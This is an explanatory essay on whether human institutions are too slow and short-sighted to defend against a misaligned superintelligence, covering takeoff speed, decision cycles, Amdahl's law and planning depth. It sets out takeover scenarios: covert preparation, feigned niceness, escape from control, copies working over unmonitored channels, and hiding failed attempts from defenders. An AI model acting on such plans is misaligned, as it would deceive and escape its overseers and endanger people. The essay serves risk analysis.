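# Whether Human Institutions Are Too Slow and Too Short-Sighted to Defend Against a Superintelligence

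## The argument and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking, including planning. It is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Much of the work in AI safety aims to keep a misaligned superintelligence from ever existing. A separate question is whether people could defend themselves against one with the governments, companies and armies they have. Many writers on AI risk doubt it, arguing that human institutions notice, decide and act too slowly, and plan too few steps ahead, to stop such an opponent.

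Different writers put the argument differently. In numbered steps it runs:

1. A misaligned superintelligence may appear after a short takeoff, the takeoff being the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.
2. Human institutions need days to years to complete a decision cycle, meaning the steps from a threat's appearance to an effective answer.
3. The AI acts and plans faster than that, so it completes its own decision cycle many times while its human opponents complete one (a speed asymmetry).
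4. The AI also plans more deeply. It foresees and prepares for its opponents' moves, and they cannot do the same to it (a strategic-depth asymmetry).
5. So no human defence can succeed once the AI acts.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, ran an online reading group on the book that year, and her notes follow it chapter by chapter.

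Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A slow takeoff gives a legislature time to pass a law, watch it fail and pass a better one, but in a fast one people have little to rely on except what they set up beforehand.

To reason about which length is likely, Bostrom uses a simple equation, which Grace's notes in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) give in words and which in symbols is

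$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") and *R* is how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). At first people supply most of the effort. Bostrom calls the point after which the system itself supplies most of it the crossover. Grace shows how far an ordinary company is from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvement about 0.05% faster. Past the crossover the feedback is much stronger. If *O* grows in proportion to *I* while *R* stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If *R* falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. If *R* also grows in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows only linearly.

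Bostrom expected the effort to rise and thought the difficulty would probably fall, so he considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. Grace wrote out his reasoning in ten steps, said she did not think it held, and called it one of the most controversial arguments in the book.

A short takeoff matters to Bostrom because it could give one system a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition. Step 5 amounts to the claim that the AI would have such a lead over human institutions. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) lays out the reasoning. A project gets the advantage if the gap between it and its rivals is big enough, and a faster takeoff makes the gap bigger. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A project with a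 six-month lead would finish a one-week takeoff before its rivals had started, but in a ten-year takeoff they would stay close behind it throughout.

Grace adds that copies of an AI might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive lead, if different companies and states controlled different copies. The argument in the numbered list therefore works only if the AI acts as a single agent, or as many copies with a common plan.

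Bostrom also distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take, which *Superintelligence 5*, another of Grace's notes, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, and does best on tasks that they can split into parts and work on at the same time.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however long they take, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

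Bostrom thinks any one of these could eventually build the other two, so over the long run all three could accomplish the same things. In the short run they differ, which would matter to a defender with only days to respond.

### The argument from speed alone

Ten years after the book, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), by Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, set out the part of the argument that concerns speed. The page is part of a wiki that collects arguments for and against the view that AI is an existential risk ("x-risk"), a risk of human extinction or something comparably final. The argument about speed has four steps. Advances in AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. Faster change leaves people less able to control what happens, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.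 Events could move so fast that people have almost no part in them. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

The page compares this to stopping a car. The distance a car needs to stop has two parts, the distance it covers before the driver reacts and the distance it covers while braking:

$$d = v\,t_{\text{react}} + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. Better brakes raise *a* and shrink the second term. They do nothing to the first. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 100 km/h covers about 42 metres before the car begins to slow, and would do so with perfect brakes. In the analogy the brakes are whatever powers people have to halt a dangerous process, and the reaction time is how long they take to start using them.

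Grace and her co-authors point out that "speed" could mean four things here:

- AI systems act much faster than the people they replace.
- Developers produce new AI systems much faster than anyone produced earlier technologies of similar impact.
- AI systems produce other new technologies, such as weapons, unusually fast.
- Technological change alters society faster than it used to.

Step 3 of the numbered argument covers only faster action. Faster development of AI systems belongs with the short takeoff in step 1. On this point AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in 2021 that if little time passes between the first serious warning shots (incidents that reveal the danger before it is overwhelming) and the arrival of highly capable AI agents, researchers and officials have less time to act on the evidence. The other two versions don't require a hostile AI or any other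 adversary. People could lose control of events because weapons or social changes arrived faster than anyone could absorb them. This makes the AI Impacts argument broader than the numbered argument, and its conclusion vaguer.

The same page lists five counterarguments. First, it is unclear that AI will speed up progress much more than other technologies do. Second, it is unclear that deliberate steering has much effect on whether civilisations survive. Third, AI will probably help people detect and respond to risks faster, as well as speeding up the risks themselves. Fourth, the destruction of humanity would be an extremely rare event, so anyone who predicts it should carry a heavy burden of proof. Fifth, the argument seems to apply to many technologies, which makes it a poor guide to which of them deserve worry. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) includes a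 shorter version of the argument and a related objection that the pace at which humans can take part in events is not fixed, and AI may raise it.

### Why speed and depth are separate claims

The four steps above don't require the AI to be a better strategist than people. Strategic depth is how many moves ahead, and across how many contingencies, an agent can usefully plan, and it is separate from speed. A program that answers every chess move within a millisecond but looks only one move ahead is fast and shallow. Otto von Bismarck thought no faster than other nineteenth-century politicians, but he had great strategic depth. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, gives him as one of its examples. He united Germany through three short wars, and several times left his rivals with a result that they had the formal power to prevent but no practical way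 to stop.

Other writers on AI risk also separate the two. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a companion to the page on speed, lists quality of thought, speed and cheapness as different forms of AI superiority. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) rests on a mismatch "in speed, complexity, and depth of thought" between humans and superintelligence. To explain the speed part, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who runs at one fiftieth of the speed of the company. Each time the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, which is ten working weeks. The staff mean well but still find ways to work around a boss who is hardly ever available. The boss loses control through slowness alone, without being out-planned by anyone.

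Depth of planning would matter most before any open conflict. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, as Grace's *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, the AI first prepares covertly. It makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes from human control if it has to. It acts openly only afterwards. "Once it acts", in step 5, refers to this open phase, and by then a deep planner would have chosen the moment. Bostrom also says that an AI has a "cognitive superpower" only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so out-planning any one general or minister is not enough.

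The claims about speed and depth reinforce each other. The standard remedy in safety engineering for a controller that is too slow to react is to have it predict and act early. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), named after a method of accident analysis that treats safety as a problem of control, considers this remedy for human controllers of AI. Humans may be unable to predict a complex, fast system well, in which case acting early does not help them much either. If Step 4 is correct, a defender who accepts the speed claim cannot count on foresight to compensate.

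### The decision cycle, and defences that do not need one

A decision cycle has five steps: detect, interpret, decide, coordinate and act. Suppose a customer in a shop slips a packet of razor blades into his coat. An employee has to see it (detect), work out whether he is stealing or just has his hands full (interpret), choose whether to confront him, call security or let it go (decide), and radio a description to the guard at the door (coordinate). The guard then has to stop him (act). If the man reaches the street before she radios, the guard's skill makes no difference.

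A shop can get through all five steps in under a minute because two people carry them out. In a government, a different body may be responsible for each step, and many of these bodies work to fixed schedules. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration must announce a meeting of its advisory committees at least 15 days ahead. They argue that faster technology does not speed up human thought, conversation or institutional calendars, so a tenfold acceleration of technology would feel like living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Control requires time as well as authority. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, lists three conditions for meaningful human control: somebody inside the organisation has the power to intervene, somebody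 independent can check from outside, and both have time to act while they can still change the outcome.

Some of the shop's protection does not depend on the five steps. If the owner keeps razor blades in a locked cabinet, the thief fails whether or not anyone is watching. A *standing defence* is a protection, such as a lock, software patch, vaccine or circuit breaker, that is in place before an attack and works without any new human decision. A *reactive response* is action that people choose and carry out after an attack has begun. Training falls in between, because it shortens the decision cycle but employees still have to go through it. Grace remarks in *Superintelligence 5* that when someone steals chewing gum from the American retail chain Target, an employee can respond as fast as any individual could, because the company did its thinking in advance, perhaps over months or years.

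The distinction shows up in formal statements of the speed claim too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the mismatch as

$$\tau_{\text{AI}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

where the left side is the typical interval between consequential changes in deployed AI and the right side is the time that people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. They note at once that the inequality does not show that existing safeguards are inadequate, since restrictions may already cover the new behaviour.

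The main reply to the argument starts from the fact that steps 2 and 3 concern reactive responses. A thief who moves a thousand times faster than the staff still has to open the cabinet, so the outcome may depend on what people prepared and hardly at all on how fast they react. Step 4 counts against this reply, because a deep planner would be an adaptive opponent, one that observes defences and changes its plan to avoid them. Such a thief might wait for an employee to unlock the cabinet, or persuade her to hand over the key.

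### The practical conclusion

Anyone who accepts all five steps has reason to think that hardening society is futile against a superintelligence, though secure software, stockpiles of medicine and well-drilled emergency services may be worth having for other reasons. The remaining options are to prevent the system from coming into existence, or to have an aligned AI (one that pursues the goals its makers intended) of similar power on humanity's side when it does.

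MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar view as common among people who expect superintelligence, and reject it. On that view everything depends on alignment, because people lose control permanently if they fail at it, and the aligned AI solves their other problems if they succeed. The idea of using AI to guard against AI is older than Bostrom's book. In a talk at Stanford in October 2007, transcribed by a commenter on Grace's notes, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted that humans would probably be unable to monitor AIs, because AIs would think faster and more powerfully, "but AIs could monitor AIs". He wanted a large population of humans and AIs under a common constitution, in which each member would have an interest in stopping any other that broke the rules.

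## How much faster an AI could be, and what speed buys

Step 3 of the argument requires an AI that completes its decision cycle many times while people complete one. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, illustrates the size of that gap with a film of a train pulling into a station in slow motion, in which the people on the platform barely move. He began showing the film before explaining AI risk because, for years, people had asked him for a single story of how things go wrong. When he gave them one, they thought of a way to avoid that particular story and went back to believing there was no risk.

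Critch then asks the viewer to picture AI systems all over the world that decide and act 10 million times faster than people. They would fit 10 million years of activity into each calendar year. To them, people would be almost stationary, about as responsive as plants, which human civilisation has not shown much regard for.

### Ten million times faster, or a hundred

The factor of 10 million is a ratio of two switching rates. A transistor in an ordinary chip switches about a billion times a second (1 GHz), and a busy neuron fires about a hundred times a second (100 Hz):

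$$\frac{10^9\ \text{Hz}}{10^2\ \text{Hz}} = 10^7$$

Several readers objected that the speed of a component is not the speed of the whole system. One firing of a neuron does more computation than one switch of a transistor, and if imitating a firing takes 1,000 switches, the ratio falls to 10,000. The brain also runs billions of neurons at once. A computer 100,000 times worse than the brain at working in parallel would be only 100 times faster overall. One reader noted that object-detection programs for video struggle to process 60 frames a second on modern hardware, though they are much smaller than the systems Critch has in mind. The same reader thought 100 times was entirely plausible and that most of the argument still held at that speed. Critch has elsewhere given a range of 100 to 1,000,000 times.

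The film supports the lower figures too. Another reader calculated from the frame rates (1,300 a second in the camera, 50 on the screen) that it probably runs only about 26 times slower than life, yet the people in it already look like statues.

A system doesn't need to run every part at top speed. A fly has a tiny brain but can escape a swatting hand because the few circuits it needs for that are fast. An AI could similarly leave urgent decisions to a small, fast program and use slower, more intensive computation for planning.

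At 100 times human speed, an AI would have 100 days of thinking time in one day, and the Food and Drug Administration's 15 days' notice of a meeting would give it more than four years. At 10,000 times, it would have 27 years of thinking time in one day, and at 10 million times, about 116 days in one second. Light needs about 67 thousandths of a second to reach the far side of the Earth, so at the highest of these speeds, a message to a copy there would take nearly eight days of the AI's thinking time to arrive.

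Current systems already produce text at close to 100 times human speed. A language model that writes 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, an ordinary rate for a commercial model, produces about 75 words a second. That is roughly 30 times as fast as people speak and 110 times as fast as most people type. The useful rate is lower for models that reason at length before answering, because much of their output is reasoning that nobody reads.

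The gains in finished work are much smaller. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers reported being about 4 times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

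### Why fast thinking may not make a fast plan

The gap between writing 100 times faster and working twice as fast has a standard explanation in computing, Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl used it in the 1960s to show why extra processors help less than people expect. If a share *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \dfrac{p}{s}}$$

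If AI does its share of an engineer's job 100 times faster and the engineer's output doubles, that share is about half the job. If output quadruples, the share is about three quarters. The rest is whatever the AI does not speed up, such as waiting for a test to finish or getting a colleague to agree.

The same arithmetic applies to a plan for attacking people. Such a plan might take 100 days, ten for thinking and ninety for laboratory work, manufacture and shipping. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in about a quarter of an hour, but the other work still takes ninety days, so the whole plan is about 1.1 times as fast. If 99 of the days were for thinking and one for action, the plan would take about 26 hours, which is about 91 times as fast.

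| Share of the plan that is thinking | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 10 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a plan's time, the plan can't be sped up by more than 1/(1−*p*), however fast the AI thinks. When a plan is nine-tenths thinking, an AI that thinks 100 times faster finishes it 9.2 times faster, and one that thinks 10 million times faster finishes it about 10 times faster. The dispute over Critch's number therefore matters a lot only for plans that are almost entirely thinking.

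Critch's readers gave several examples of steps that stay slow. A military drone under an AI's control would act sooner because it would not wait for a human operator's permission to fire, but it would not fly faster. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a drone that moved 100 times faster would need 10,000 times the energy, and nobody has built drones to withstand that. Human intermediaries are also slow, so an AI that needs a person to sign or carry something has to wait. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, allow that even AI systems with generally superhuman abilities might not speed up technology much, because running experiments and building supply chains for specialised materials take time.

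### Attacks that are mostly thinking

Of these kinds of attack, breaking into computers comes closest to being pure computation. The attacker has to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it and move through the network, and all of that is computation apart from the time the target machines take to respond. An AI could do its part of fraud or persuasion quickly, but the victim still reads and hesitates at human speed. In a biological attack, AI could speed up the design of a pathogen, but it could speed up the making and testing much less. An attack with machines would be the slowest unless the machines already existed, since somebody has to build the factories.

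A low speedup for the attacker may not help the defender, who also has slow steps. Chan and colleagues think that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, threats and protections could both advance at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. They are more worried about biology. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus then copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time. Even a pandemic that takes months to spread will outpace a vaccination campaign that takes longer. The outcome therefore depends on which side has more slow steps left after the design work is done.

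### Working in parallel and around slow steps

Amdahl's law treats the slow part of a job as fixed, but an AI might shrink it. Critch's defenders stress that an AI could run many copies of itself. A thousand copies could research a thousand people, phone them all at once, and hang up on anyone who was not persuaded. They could also earn money in a thousand remote jobs and set up companies whose employees did the physical work. Each conversation would also go better than a human's would, because the AI could consider a sentence from several angles and check its facts in the time a person normally takes to reply.

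Running more copies of an AI speeds up work that can be divided, but not work in which each step has to wait for the one before. Concrete takes days to harden however many crews are on the site, and a thousand callers cannot make one official decide faster. Using copies to call a thousand people also raises the risk of discovery, since any of those people might report the call. One reader answered that the AI would use a different pretext each time, so the pattern would take a while to emerge. Another conceded that the AI would first need communication channels that nobody was monitoring.

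Timing may matter more than the number of copies. If the AI finishes the slow steps, such as buying goods and hiring employees, during the covert phase of Bostrom's takeover scenario, almost all the remaining work is thinking, and the bottom row of the table describes the defender's situation. The slow steps still take time, during which people could notice them. Physical bottlenecks therefore help a defender who is watching for preparations but do little for one who starts looking when the attack begins.

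### How fast AI is improving

Speed also matters in step 1 of the argument, the short takeoff. An AI that starts out thinking only ten times faster than people would soon be a much stronger opponent if its abilities doubled every week.

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time, in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), are closer to four months.

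A correction in March 2026 cut METR's time-horizon values for recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in the spring, so the chart can no longer show whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down. The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how fast the AI does it. A constant doubling time, however short, gives steady exponential growth, but the kind of takeoff Bostrom feared needs the doubling time to keep shrinking.

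That could happen if AI took over the work of improving AI. Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, cite Anthropic's figures on how much of this work AI already does. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development on its own, with only broad human supervision, and by August it did 26%. Yet in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. Amdahl's law would lead one to expect this, since speeding up a quarter of the work isn't enough to double the overall pace.

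### Whether the loop feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues give the clearest test of whether AI research has become self-sustaining, by which they mean that AI alone would keep accelerating progress with no growth in human researchers or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if a gain in algorithms, sent once round, comes back larger than it started. In simplified notation the condition is

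$$r \times e \times k > 1$$

Here *r* is the return to research, the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort. The economists set it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. *k* is the gain in capability from better algorithms. They estimate it at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency. The unknown is *e*, the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point. With these values, *e* has to exceed about 0.15, so each point must make research more than about 15% more productive.

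They estimate *e* by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives a gain of 9% per point, and a loop that returns a little under 0.6 of what goes in. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. They stress that the estimate is rough, and they think *e* is rising.

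The result is also sensitive to *r*. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research in three AI subfields. At 1.2, the loop would return about 0.7. At 1.9, it would return slightly more than 1, which would reverse the conclusion, but only if the fourfold gain is accurate.

Chan and colleagues mainly ask what would happen after full automation, when AI systems make up the whole research workforce and each improvement enlarges that workforce. Progress would then accelerate if *r* were above 1. If *r* stayed at the estimated levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

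Chan and colleagues discuss several possible obstacles, including diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time. The evidence on computing power is mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI may speed up only part of the research. If two necessary processes each use computing power and AI makes one of them vastly more efficient, total efficiency rises only until the other process limits it, which is another case of Amdahl's law. They therefore expect "growth spurts."

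Training is the most obvious slow process, since a run can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model, but it is unclear how far that goes. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this generation time, the time one round of the loop takes, largely decides what kind of explosion is possible. Growth can reach infinity on a finite date, as some economic models predict, only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each generation takes three months, and four successive generations multiply the AI's ability by two, four, eight and sixteen. After a year, its ability would be 1,024 times what it was at the start. That growth is faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity. Defenders can take only limited comfort from this, because a thousandfold gain in a year would be enough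 to overwhelm most preparations.

The start of such a process might not be visible either. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback can become self-amplifying before progress accelerates, and progress can be rapid without any self-amplification. Improvements that pass between organisations can also make the field as a whole self-amplifying when no single company is. An official who waits for progress to accelerate, or who watches only one laboratory, could therefore miss the start of self-amplification.

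Forecasters disagree about how likely any of this is. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record of prediction) gave 8%. Clark said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His prediction concerns a different event, since an AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of that growth.

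Even a real acceleration might be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in the near term for abilities that a computer can check quickly, such as writing software or proving theorems, than for the broad abilities that most of the economy depends on. An AI could then become superhuman at software well before it could run a laboratory or a supply chain. That would give society more time to prepare for most kinds of attack, but the least time for attacks on computer systems, which require little besides thinking.

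## Whether a deeper planner must win: the theoretical dispute

An AI that thinks fast could still lose to people who plan better, so step 4 of the argument is the assumption that the AI is also the deeper planner. Bostrom calls this ability "strategizing", which means making long-term plans to reach distant goals, and lists it among the cognitive superpowers an AI might have. People would start with nearly all the money, weapons and territory, and writers on AI risk disagree about whether better planning could overcome that advantage. Most of them argue by analogy with chess or the Spanish and Portuguese conquests.

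### Certain defeat by unknown means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim in their book that if developers build superhuman AI, people will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In a passage quoted in *Book review*, an online discussion of the book, they admit that they don't know when the world would end or what the headlines about AI will be in two years, but they still consider the final outcome an "easy call".

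Chess shows that someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. An amateur playing Stockfish, a program stronger than any human, can be sure of losing but cannot predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky describes Stockfish fighting for every pawn and defeating whatever strategy its opponent tries.

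Chess ratings give a number for this confidence. If two players have Elo ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the first player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimates a 1 in 500 chance of beating a master rated 2,200 and a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Magnus Carlsen, rated 2,853. These odds fit a player rated about 1,100. By the same rating formula, Carlsen would score about one point in 56 games against Stockfish 14, rated 3,549. Titotal warns that the estimates are crude for such large rating gaps, and adds that the real odds against Carlsen would depend more on whether he was drunk, a factor the formula leaves out because it covers only what happens on the board.

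The chess argument is a reply to critics who ask how an AI would defeat humanity and then look for a flaw in the plan. Finding a flaw proves little, because a better planner would look for a plan without one. Yudkowsky has described a plan in which an AI secretly spreads engineered bacteria that kill everyone within the same second. He offers it only as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could devise.

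The argument doesn't establish that a conflict over the world would resemble chess. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* objects that chess players start with equal armies. It values a pawn at about 200 rating points, so that without its queen AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, would fall from about 3,500 to about 1,500 and lose reliably to a grandmaster. The calculation is doubtful, because a pawn is worth more rating points to strong players than to weak ones, and engines trained to play without a queen have since beaten grandmasters in fast games. But a large enough handicap does defeat any amount of skill, since a lone king cannot beat a king and queen.

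Other differences from chess favour the AI. Both chess players know every legal move, whereas an AI might exploit a software flaw its opponents did not know about or use a weapon they did not know was possible. Its handicap would also depend on how much money, equipment and authority people had already given it.

Chess is weak evidence about strategic depth in particular. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human sees at once that the game is a draw. The chess program Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches far enough ahead for the 50-move rule to apply, which allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Stockfish has a short horizon in this sense, but it beats every human because it calculates the next stretch of the game more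 accurately.

### People with short-term AI against an AI with long-term goals

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made the best-known case against the idea that deep planning is decisive. They accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields, and assume for the sake of argument that someone could build an AI that plans over years.

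They first separate short-term from long-term goals. Designing a bridge, winning a chess game and writing software are short-term goals, because someone can judge the product on its own merits. Raising a country's output over a generation is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until it has been carried out. Taking over the world is also a long-term goal, since it involves long periods and many other agents.

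In a conflict with an AI that has long-term goals, people would have AI engineers, programmers and hackers of their own, all with short-term goals. The long-term AI would therefore have to beat future people equipped with these tools, which is harder than beating people as they are today. Barak and Edelman conclude that loss of control requires both a powerful AI with long-term goals and several key domains in which only AIs with long-term goals are powerful.

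Their main reason for doubting this is that planning skill brings smaller returns as the horizon lengthens. Many real systems are chaotic in a loose sense: small uncertainties grow until forecasts become useless. Complex weather models beat simple ones for days or weeks ahead, and after that they do no better than a simple baseline. The standard formula for the horizon of a chaotic system shows why skill buys so little:

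$$T \approx t_2 \,\log_2\frac{E}{e_0}$$

Here $T$ is how far ahead a forecast stays useful, $t_2$ is the time an error takes to double, $e_0$ is the initial error and $E$ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. If errors double every month and the initial error is a thousandth of the largest tolerable error, the forecast stays useful for about ten months. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten more months.

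Barak and Edelman then imagine two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser proposes a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how it would improve something measurable, such as market share. The human leaders decide and check the results. An AI chief executive instead picks a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only a huge tree of moves can justify. The company benefits only if it follows the strategy to the end, so its directors have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman find little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and doubt that sensible directors would agree to one.

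They support this with data on Swedish men from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The scores come from the army's entrance tests and have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
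| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large firms, who have the longest planning horizons, score lower on cognitive tests than doctors, though they earn three times as much. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

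Their last reason is that reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a reward for success, becomes harder as tasks get longer. If the reward comes only after $H$ steps and each step has a probability $p$ of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching any reward is $(1-p)^H$. With a 1% risk at each step, the system gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful AIs on short tasks, and they see no reason why every such AI should acquire the same long-term goal. Developers have since made reinforcement learning work far beyond games, and METR's time horizon has grown from minutes to many hours. That is still short compared with the strategies Barak and Edelman discuss, which take years to play out.

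### How far ahead an attacker has to see

Even if nobody can predict the distant future, an attacker may not need to. A sailor who cannot forecast next week's wind can still reach port by correcting course every few hours. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy called its use of chaos theory a mistake. Economic output and technology have grown for centuries rather than varying randomly around an average. A planner can therefore aim to accumulate resources and technology and expect them to be useful in almost any future.

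Barak replied that the long-run future has a predictable part, which simple rules forecast best, and a chaotic part, which no one can forecast. But the AI could follow a simple rule too, such as gathering resources without attracting attention. Whoever carried out the rule better would then win, and that depends on short-term tasks like programming and hacking, where Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest. Another commenter similarly argued that a superintelligence with no advantage in long-range planning would choose simple, short plans in areas where it did have an advantage, such as breaking into computers and spreading copies of itself.

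Barak argues that both sides in hacking would have AI tools, so attackers and defenders would go on racing to find the same flaws, one to exploit them and the other to repair them. That is plausible for software, but it assumes that the people's tools work as intended and that the two sides are equally fast. Unlike the AI chief executive, the AI adviser has to wait for a human to approve each decision. Chess is again discouraging. Barak and Edelman note that teams of humans and programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything.

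A reader of the original essay objected that an AI needs to find only one winning strategy, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. Having many options does help an attacker. Ten independent plans that each have a 20% chance of success give an 89% chance that at least one works. In practice, a failed plan might expose the attacker before it could try the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure has a probability $d$ of exposing the AI and ending its campaign, its overall chance of success is

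$$P = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

If $p$ is 20% and every failure exposes the AI, it succeeds 20% of the time. If half its failures expose it, it succeeds 33% of the time, and if only a tenth do, 71%. The formula generously assumes that the AI has unlimited attempts and that defenders can stop it once they notice it. Still, it suggests that an attacker with no long-range foresight could win by hiding its failures, and that defenders gain a great deal from noticing them.

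### What the Swedish scores can show

The Swedish figures are the most concrete evidence in the essay, but they reveal little about a superintelligence. If success as a chief executive depends on many qualities, chief executives will be good at all of them and extraordinary at few. Suppose it depended equally on fifteen unrelated qualities, one of them cognitive ability, and firms chose the best person in every thousand. The people chosen would average only 0.87 standard deviations above the mean on each quality, almost exactly the score of the heads of large Swedish firms. The table would look the same even though cognitive ability mattered as much as any other quality.

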